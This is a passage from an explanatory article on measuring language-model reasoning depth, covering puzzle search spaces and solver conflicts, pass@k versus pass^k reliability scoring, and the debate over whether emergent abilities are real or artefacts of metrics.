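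Later results support this. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same 1,000 puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter version solved 48% of the puzzles with search spaces between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰, where Llama 3.1 405B, about a hundred times larger, had solved 1.5%. The Qwen3 model solved 6% of the puzzles above 10¹⁰. Skaisgiris and colleagues also added 400 larger puzzles to leave room for stronger systems, with up to eight houses, ten attributes and a search space of about 10⁴⁶.

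### Counting a solver's dead ends

The formula for the search space ignores the clues. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes could come with 25 clues that each state which house has a particular value. Solving it would only require copying the clues into the grid, but its search space would still contain about 25 billion possible grids. Lin and colleagues avoid such cases by deleting clues at random as long as the solution stays unique. Even so, two puzzles of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

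Their second unit addresses this by counting the *conflicts* that Z3, a widely used solver program, runs into on each puzzle. A conflict occurs when Z3 tries an assignment, reaches a contradiction and has to back up. Because the count varies from run to run, they averaged 32 runs per puzzle. A puzzle with zero conflicts can usually be solved by working forward from the clues. Most of the language models struggled once the average exceeded 20.

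The models tended to reason for longer as the conflict count rose. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its reasoning stopped growing beyond about 30 conflicts. The weakness of this unit is that a different solver, or a different way of writing the clues as formulas, could produce different counts for the same puzzles.

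Search-space size and the number of solver conflicts usually rise together, but not always. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) uses a puzzle set called ZebraLogic-Hard. Its search spaces are about as large as those of the original puzzles, but it causes substantially more conflicts in the Z3 solver. On a search-space axis, the two sets would appear about equally difficult, although the newer puzzles are harder to solve.

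An output limit can look like a depth limit here too. Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per reply on the original puzzles. At 400 tokens per conflict, that is enough for about 10 conflicts, and the o1 models' reasoning alone averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The version of Qwen3-4B trained to think before answering did worst of the three models they tested at that size, solving 79% of the smallest puzzles, 8% of the next group and none of the rest. The version without that training solved 98%, 86%, 48% and 6% of the four groups, from smallest to largest. Most plausibly, many of the thinking version's replies ran out of tokens before the answer.

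Skaisgiris and colleagues also gave the models an exact solver. The language model translates each clue into a formal constraint, and the solver either finds the grid or reports that the constraints allow no solution or more than one. The model can then correct its translation. With this help, a version of Qwen3-4B that had solved none of the puzzles with search spaces above 10¹⁰ solved 51.5% of them. Because the solver does all the searching, the size of the search space no longer measures the model's work. The number of clues the model translates would be a better measure.

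### What the units track

The table lists both counts. For the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs, the search space is the 3ⁿ possible positions given in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026). For river crossing, it is every way to place six people and the boat on two banks, including those that break the rules.

| Puzzle | Length of the answer | Possible arrangements |
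|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 8 discs | 255 moves | 6,561 |
| Hanoi, 20 discs | 1,048,575 moves | 3.5 billion |
| River crossing, 3 pairs | 11 crossings | 128 |
| Logic grid, 4 houses, 5 attributes | 20 cells | 8 million |
| Logic grid, 5 houses, 5 attributes | 25 cells | 25 billion |

The number of moves measures how long a model can keep applying a rule without a mistake. Search-space size roughly indicates how many possibilities a model has to rule out, and the number of solver conflicts is a closer measure. River crossing puzzles have few moves and a small search space, yet models that completed much longer Hanoi solutions failed them, so neither unit captures how hard it is to apply a rule correctly once. Al-Negheimish and colleagues similarly contrast their Prolog proofs with logic grids. The proofs involve no backtracking, and models still failed them in a much smaller search space than the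 10⁷ of *ZebraLogic*.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. The newest were GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which later models have overtaken. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% past a threshold that differed between puzzles. Better results on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

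They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply. They also propose that a model that truly follows an algorithm should decline gradually, while one that relies on matching patterns should fail abruptly. For the Tower of Hanoi, the result of this test depends on whether the tester plots accuracy against discs or moves. The accuracy of the model that gets 99.33% of moves right stays high, plunges, and levels off near zero when plotted against the number of discs, with the steepest drop at about 150 moves, between 7 and 8 discs. The same results plotted against the number of moves fall fastest at the first move and then ever more slowly, with no threshold.

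Each disc added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so the number of discs is in effect a logarithmic scale of moves. If a new generation makes half as many errors per move, the depth at which it succeeds half the time doubles in moves but grows by only one disc. A tenfold reduction in errors adds a little over three discs. Two teams could therefore accurately describe the same results as steady progress in discs or rapid growth in moves. This confusion also contributes to the dispute over apparent jumps between generations.

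The same choice arises with logic grids. Going from four houses to five, with five attributes, multiplies the search space by 3,125, from about 8 million possible grids to about 25 billion. On a logarithmic scale the increase is much smaller, because the number of successive halvings needed to single out one grid rises only from about 23 to about 35. A solver that tried every grid would do 3,125 times the work, whereas one that could halve the possibilities at every step would do only about 50% more. Lin and colleagues plot search space on a logarithmic axis and label it as such. A claim that one generation "doubled" another's depth should also specify the scale, because doubling the search space of the four-house puzzle adds one halving, while doubling its logarithm adds about 23 and multiplies the number of grids by about 8 million.

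## One attempt against many: scoring only consistent success

An accuracy-depth curve shows how often a model is right, but not whether it would be right again on the same problem. Researchers test this by running each problem several times. They then report either *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. Both equal ordinary accuracy when *k* = 1.

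### Estimating the two scores

Researchers who test code generation favour pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, because software can run every attempt and pick one that works. A customer service agent has to get each case right the first time, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which measures how often all k attempts succeed. In *τ-bench*, an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) handles returns and flight changes while another model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% eight times in a row.

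Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed. Yao and colleagues use these estimates, averaged over all tasks:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, there are 45 ways to choose eight attempts, and only one leaves out both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. A more obvious method, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power, gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

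The obvious method would be right if the model's true success rate were exactly 0.8. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, and raising it to the eighth power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. For example, 0.9⁸ is 43% and 0.7⁸ is 5.8%, which average 24%, while 0.8⁸ is 16.8%. For a model whose true rate is 80%, the obvious method would give 28.7% on average over many sets of ten attempts. The combinatorial formula gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer, and these results average exactly 0.8⁸. The formula's estimate for any one task is poor, but its average over many tasks is accurate. For pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that the obvious method consistently gives too low a figure.

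### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The models act as agents for five invented companies, including a hotel group and a car insurer, and a typical task is to change a booking or add a driver to a policy. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and fails the attempt if any change is missing, wrong or extra. The table shows five of the models.

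| Model | One attempt | At least 1 of 20 | pass^20 as published | Solved 20 of 20 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 7.5% | 415 |

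Two columns report consistent success because Li and colleagues chose the obvious method for pass^20. With only 20 attempts, the combinatorial formula gives a task zero unless every attempt succeeded, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 almost certainly wasn't calculated with the obvious method. It equals the share of tasks that the model solved in all 20 attempts, and the obvious method would have given a higher figure if Opus 5 had solved even one other task 15 times or more. This share is therefore safer for comparing models.

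Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20) than any other model, but it solved only about one in seven every time (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20. Whether Astra is an improvement on OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 also depends on the scoring rule. Astra is behind GPT-5.4 on single attempts and further behind on pass@20, but it solved 231 tasks every time, against 128 for GPT-5.4.

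Astra also failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each task has only one accepted result, so a model that consistently interprets a company policy differently from the test's designers would fail every attempt at a task that depends on that interpretation.

Like the zero-error horizon, pass^20 can change because of a single accident. Li and colleagues count server errors as failures, and their simulated users sometimes made claims that the task did not support. Automatic reviewers flagged 6.3% of the users' follow-up messages for such claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags. If outside accidents spoiled 1% of attempts, single-attempt accuracy would barely change, but 18% of the tasks that a model would otherwise always solve would have at least one failure in 20 attempts.

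In about 80% of failures on these tasks, averaged across the models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. A high pass^20 therefore reflects skill at handling software as well as the ability to complete a chain of dependent steps.

Smaller agent tests show similar gaps. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Sol each failed 5 of 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts, so both had a pass@8 of 80%. Sol solved eight tasks on every attempt, for a pass^8 of 32%, while Grok solved only one, for a pass^8 of 4%. A model's consistency also varies between tests. Kimi-K3 was erratic on Thinkingbox, but in *E-Bench* (2026) it solved 58.8% of tasks on all three attempts, slightly more than GPT-5.5 at 57.6%.

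### Random and item-specific failures

Suppose two models both average 60% on a test. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, so its failures are *item-specific*. The other solves every task 60% of the time, so its failures are *random*. The first model has a pass^20 and a pass@20 of 60%. The second has a pass^20 of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, and a pass@20 of almost exactly 100%.

Real models fall between these extremes. If repeated attempts at a task are independent, pass^k is the average over all tasks of each task's success rate raised to the power *k*. The curve of a power bends upwards, so the average of the powers is never less than the power of the average. If *m* is the average success rate,

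*m*^*k* ≤ pass^*k* ≤ *m*

The score equals the lower limit when every task has the same success rate, and the upper limit when the model always solves or always fails each task.

GPT-4o scored about 25% on pass^8 in the τ-bench retail tasks, against a lower limit of 2%. Astra scored 45.6% on pass^20 in Thinkingbox, against a lower limit of 0.002%. Both models' failures were therefore far from purely random.

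*SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by single-attempt accuracy. Using the strict shares on Thinkingbox, this ratio is 0.78 for Astra, 0.71 for Opus 5, 0.39 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. Because the ratio measures only consistency, a model that always solved one easy task and failed all the others would score a perfect 1.

### The effect on reliable depth

Under the constant-error model, a model whose errors are independent from one attempt to the next succeeds on all *k* attempts at a problem of depth *d* with probability *p*^(*kd*), where *p* is its accuracy per step. Setting this equal to a threshold *t* gives

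*d* = ln *t* / (*k* × ln *p*)

Requiring all *k* attempts to be correct therefore divides the reliable depth by *k*. Accepting any one correct attempt out of *k* increases the depth, but each additional attempt adds less. The table shows the half-success depth of a model that gets 99% of steps right.

| Attempts | At least one correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 157 | 23 |
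| 8 | 248 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 336 | 3.4 |

With 20 attempts, the two rules give depths that differ by a factor of almost 100 for the same model. Requiring a 50% chance that all 20 attempts succeed is equivalent to requiring a 96.6% chance that a single attempt succeeds.

If the failures are item-specific, every entry in the table becomes 69. Suppose a model always misreads a phrasing that occurs in 1% of rules. Deeper problems are more likely to contain that phrasing, so the model's accuracy falls with depth exactly as the constant-error formula predicts. But every attempt at a given problem has the same result, so requiring success on repeated attempts doesn't change the score.

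METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, fall between these cases. METR runs each task six times, and GPT-5's half-success length was about 2 hours 17 minutes of human working time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. That implies a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%, compared with 1.6% and 98.4% if the model had an even chance on every task. Requiring six successes would shorten the length of task that GPT-5 can reliably complete, but probably by much less than a factor of six. GPT-5 may still sometimes fail tasks that it "always" solved, since a model with a 90% success rate passes six runs in a row 53% of the time.

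Liu and colleagues give a formula for such a mixture when a model retries a single step. Suppose the model can never get the step right in a share *q* of cases and fails with probability *ε* per attempt in the others. After *R* attempts, the chance that it has no correct answer is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *ε*^*R*

If 10% of cases are hopeless (*q*) and each attempt at a solvable case has a 20% chance of failing (*ε*), the chance of failure falls from 28% after one attempt to 10.1% after four, and more attempts cannot bring it below 10%. Retries extend the reliable depth until hopeless cases account for nearly all remaining failures. Liu and colleagues caution that independent attempts alone do not guarantee a single failure rate for all solvable cases, which may differ in difficulty.

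Task length might also affect how repeatable success is. To measure this, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Average single-attempt success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. For example, they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are about four times as long as the shortest ones. A constant error rate would then predict 33% success for Qwen3 30B on these tasks, but it scored 22%.

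The same calculation for all ten models suggests the opposite, since eight of them did better than predicted. We would expect this if tasks differ in difficulty, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds its lower limit. Khanal and colleagues also plot only single-attempt success, although they define their reliability curve by pass^k. Their results therefore don't establish how length affects consistency.

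### Repeated attempts at deductive problems

There is less evidence from pure deduction. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) ran GPT-5 three times on each of 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, two sets of logic problems. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times on 93.6% of the FOLIO problems and 82.0% of the Multi-LogiEval problems. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, since a model can repeat a wrong answer, but they suggest that random failures were uncommon on FOLIO. When GPT-5 had to translate each FOLIO problem into formal notation as a separate first stage, agreement fell to 71.9% because the translation varied between runs.

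*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) compares how often models solve a mathematics problem in at least one of 16 attempts with how often they solve it in all 16. On Chinese college entrance problems, GPT-4o scored 79.4% by the lenient rule and 41.8% by the strict one. On problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition, it scored 29.9% and 4.0%. The strict score was about half the lenient one on the exam but about an eighth of it on the competition, which suggests that success is less repeatable on harder problems. However, the competition set evidently had only 11 problems, since all seven models' scores with greedy decoding are multiples of one eleventh.

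Reasoning at length may also make failures depend more on the particular problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares a model at two sizes, with reasoning on and off. When two attempts at a problem were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer with reasoning on. Using eight samples instead of one raised accuracy three times as much with reasoning off as with it on. If this holds for other models, repeated attempts will change the reliable depth of reasoning models less than the constant-error table suggests.

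Repetition can also filter out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance that a random guesser gets a multiple-choice question right ten times out of ten at one in ten million. On a yes-or-no question the chance is one in 1,024, so even a 50% threshold is meaningful under pass^10. This works only if the guesses vary. A model that answered "unprovable" to every PROLONG query would get the same half of the problems right every time, so its pass^10 would still be 50%.

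### Which rule suits which question

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends reporting single-attempt accuracy as the expected result, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) as the optimistic one and pass^k (the share solved in all k attempts) as the pessimistic one. Its experiments included 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten runs for each configuration on 500 software problems. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of problems per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

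pass@k is the right measure when something can cheaply recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try 20 times and keep the one proof that passes. Without a checker, a user who holds 20 different answers doesn't know which to trust.

A majority vote needs no checker. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) counts a problem as solved if more than half of a model's attempts (typically 25 in total) are correct. If the 99%-per-step model's errors are random, this rule raises its reliable depth at an 80% threshold from 22 steps to about 54, but leaves its half-success depth at 69. Voting doesn't help if the errors are item-specific.

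pass^k suits work in which the same task recurs, such as processing the same kind of refund every day. It is a poorer guide to a varied workload. If a manager gives each of the two 60% models 20 different tasks, picked at random from a large pool, both have the same 0.004% chance of completing them all. The model with item-specific failures is more useful because the manager can learn which tasks it handles and give it only those.

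All these scores also depend on the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. A lower temperature should make attempts more alike, which would bring pass@k and pass^k closer together without making the model more capable. It can also reduce accuracy. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1.0 to 0 in their own simple agent program, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored about the same at 0 as at its usual 0.2.

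Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, because rounding and the way servers group requests introduce small variations. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Comparing generations by pass^k requires the same number of attempts, the same estimator and the same source of randomness. Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 and their simulated customer at 1.0, so the customer caused much of the variation. Li and colleagues ran most of their agents at 1.0 and the simulated user at 0.3. GPT-4o's drop from 61% to under 25% and GPT-6 Astra's drop from 58% to 46% therefore don't show how much consistency improved between the two models.

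## The emergent abilities dispute and jumps in depth

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models or make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Models may solve almost none of a test's 100-step problems for several generations and then, one or two generations later, solve most of them. The newer models may have gained an ability that the older ones lacked, or every generation may have improved by a similar amount that didn't show in the scores until late. Since 2022, researchers have argued over these two explanations for *emergent abilities*, which seem absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones.

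### Abilities that arrived with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered published results for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if small models perform at about chance, larger ones perform well above it, and nobody could have predicted the change by extrapolating from the small models. On a set of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero while the computation used to train them grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

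In the most striking case, a test of word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance at 540 billion.

These results are old, and the model sizes in them are a poor guide to later models. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, because Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

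Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their findings. They wrote that if a test gives credit only when a long answer matches exactly, small compounding improvements might look like emergence. For six of the tasks they also measured *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought that scoring could be only part of the explanation, because they also saw sudden gains on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

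### How steady gains become a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a model that makes predictions. They assume that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N* / *c*)^*α*

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

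*p* = e^(−loss)

If an answer has *L* tokens, the test requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy = *p*^*L* = e^(−*L* × loss)

This is the constant-error formula with tokens in place of reasoning steps. A tester could instead count how many tokens must change to correct the answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the token edit distance. This distance is roughly *L* × (1 − *p*), so it falls in proportion to the error rate.

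A model with a loss of 1 gets 37% of tokens right. Halving the loss three times raises that share to 61%, 78% and then 88%. On a five-token answer, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 3.2 to 2.0, 1.1 and 0.6, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.7% to 8%, 29% and 54%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped suddenly with model size whenever the answer had four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They also generated more test problems, because a small test can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer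 got longer, as the formula predicts.

The same reasoning applies to an example in a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If every answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, per-digit accuracy is the fourth root of the score, which gives 32%, 53% and 95%. The middle model is about twice as large as the smallest, while the largest is 13 times as large as the middle one. Although the score jumped between the two larger models, per-digit accuracy rose more slowly there, by about 11 points per doubling of size, compared with about 19 between the two smaller models. The calculation is rough, because some answers have three digits and errors in neighbouring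 digits are related.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed abilities came. They argued that if sudden gains came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a model can improve for a long time before its score changes. The 92% figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since most of the claims will involve popular metrics whatever the cause.

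Finally, the researchers deliberately produced emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the skill abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusions are narrower than their paper's title suggests. They concede that token errors are not independent, and they say that some emergent abilities may be real.

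### Objections to the new scores

Among other objections to the re-scoring, Berti and colleagues argue that token edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2,724 when asked to add 4,237 and 5,487, it is wrong by 7,000, but only one digit differs from the correct answer, 9,724. This is a good reason not to use the measure to judge whether a model can add. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the probability of each correct digit rose smoothly, which is the only claim the measure was needed to support.

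They also point out that the plots made with the larger test set have a logarithmic vertical axis. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues needed the logarithmic axis to show that small models scored above zero, but the axis can't show that the later rise was unimportant.

Another objection is that the formula used to flag emergence in BIG-Bench can miss what most people would call a jump. It divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, and Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, despite the rise from 20% to 90%.

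The survey also cites tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which Wei and colleagues found jumps even with metrics that award partial credit. The translation task used BLEU, which compares runs of words with those in a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, because it gives zero to a text that shares no run of four words with the reference, however many single words match. A metric that awards partial credit is therefore not always smooth, and the translation result does little to settle the dispute.

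The opposite problem affects the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under this score. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing about the answer averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in a random option, but gets 0.75 if it spreads its confidence evenly. Some of the smooth improvement on this score could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident.

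### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du and colleagues looked for emergence during training instead of across finished models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each on 12 datasets after every 43 billion tokens of training text. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of math word problems), all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

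On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same tipping point, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. The Brier score was already improving above the threshold, though Du and colleagues do not count that as progress on the task, and it improved faster below the threshold. Performance climbed gradually after the tipping point. The result is therefore strong evidence that an ability can have a starting point, but weaker evidence that it arrives all at once.

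Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give a different explanation, in which luck plays a large part. They trained hundreds of small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. As networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually. The main exception was an abrupt change between two layers and three, which suggests that the task needs a minimum number of layers.

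They saw similar groups in larger models. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU in the mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others 25% or more. Random choices would earn 25%, so a score near zero means that a model failed to give valid options. Much of the split was therefore between copies that had learned the answer format and copies that had not. Learning the format is a much smaller ability than the one MMLU is meant to test.

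If this pattern holds for large models, a jump between generations could be partly luck, because a developer usually releases the result of one expensive training run. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises from 30% in one generation to 70% in the next. Then there is a 49% chance that only the newer model has the skill, a 42% chance that both models or neither have it, and a 9% chance that only the older model has it.

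*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence of a change inside the models. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence by predicting a single token. The probability it gave the correct token stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Compounding errors can't explain a jump on a one-token answer, and all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it either, because probability is a continuous measure.

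The jump coincided with several of the model's attention heads (components that each weigh earlier text separately) learning to look at the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing performance. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and all ten runs at the two largest sizes learned them. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

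Other studies add less to the dispute. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained one model of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Statistics on the model's vocabulary showed a sudden transition from fragments to real words, but the loss curves, the standard continuous metric, did not. This result fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument at least as well as it contradicts it.

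Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any. But the comparison mixes models from many developers. If each model family improved sharply at a different size, the combined curve would still be smooth.

Similar blending happens within a single model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a model of learning in which a network acquires thousands of separate skills, starting with the most common. Each skill arrives abruptly, but each accounts for so little of the text that the overall loss falls smoothly. A test that depends on one rare skill would show a jump that isn't visible in the loss curve.

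By late 2026, neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour come from a real change in a model's mechanisms.

### Five imaginary generations

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies directly to reasoning depth. The table shows five hypothetical generations of a model. Within each generation, the error rate is the same at every step, and it halves from one generation to the next.

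| Generation | Error per step | Solved at depth 20 | Solved at depth 100 | Half-success depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 2 | 4% | 44% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 3 | 2% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 4 | 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 |

The choice of test depth can make ordinary progress look like a slowdown or a sudden jump. A team that tested only at depth 20 would see gains of 25, 23, 15 and 9 percentage points and report that progress was slowing down. A team that tested only at depth 100 would see gains of 2, 12, 23 and 24 points and might describe an ability that arrived in the third or fourth generation.

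The half-success depth doubles with each generation. On a linear axis, it curves sharply upwards, because the last generation adds more steps than all the previous ones together. On a logarithmic axis, the five points lie on a straight line. The error rate, on a linear axis, falls steeply and then levels off, which could suggest that the models were running out of room to improve.

A small test makes the apparent jump at depth 100 sharper. With 50 problems, the first generation would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero 43% of the time. If both did, the first two generations would appear to lack the ability and the next three to have it. A tester would need about 4,200 problems to expect a single success from the first generation.

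BIG-Bench's formula for emergence would be little help here. It gives 3.3 for the scores at depth 100 and 3.7 for those at depth 20, so the gentler curve comes out as slightly more sudden. There are so few generations that the typical change from one to the next is a large part of the total change.

### What a real jump looks like

The table shows that steady progress can look sudden, but a sudden gain could also have another cause, such as a model starting to check its work. Suppose the third generation's successor still makes errors on 2% of steps but now catches and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective error rate would fall to 0.2% instead of the expected 1%. The table compares the two possible successors.

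| Measure | Generation 3 (2% errors) | Steady successor (1%) | Self-correcting successor (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected errors per 100 steps | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Half-success depth | 34 | 69 | 346 |
| Reliable depth at a 95% threshold | 2.5 | 5.1 | 25.6 |
| Solved at depth 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Solved at depth 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| Tower of Hanoi discs at 50% | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Both successors improve on every row, so improvement alone is not evidence of a jump. The self-correcting model stands out because it breaks the earlier pattern on every row. Each previous generation doubled the half-success depth and added one disc, while this one multiplies the depth by ten and adds three discs.

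A model's reasoning depth can also jump when it learns a general procedure. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, single-layer networks were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones, no matter how wide the networks were. Networks with more layers could add numbers longer than those in training. A single-layer network's accuracy-depth curve would stay at 100% up to the training length and then drop sharply, while the curve of a network that applied the rules of addition with occasional errors would decline gradually over a much greater range.

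These examples suggest several tests for a claimed jump in reliable depth, starting with a change of threshold. If each model's error rate per step is constant, a new generation multiplies the depth by the same factor at 50%, 80% and 95%. If depth grows a lot at one threshold and not at all at another, the improvement is more limited than a single figure suggests.

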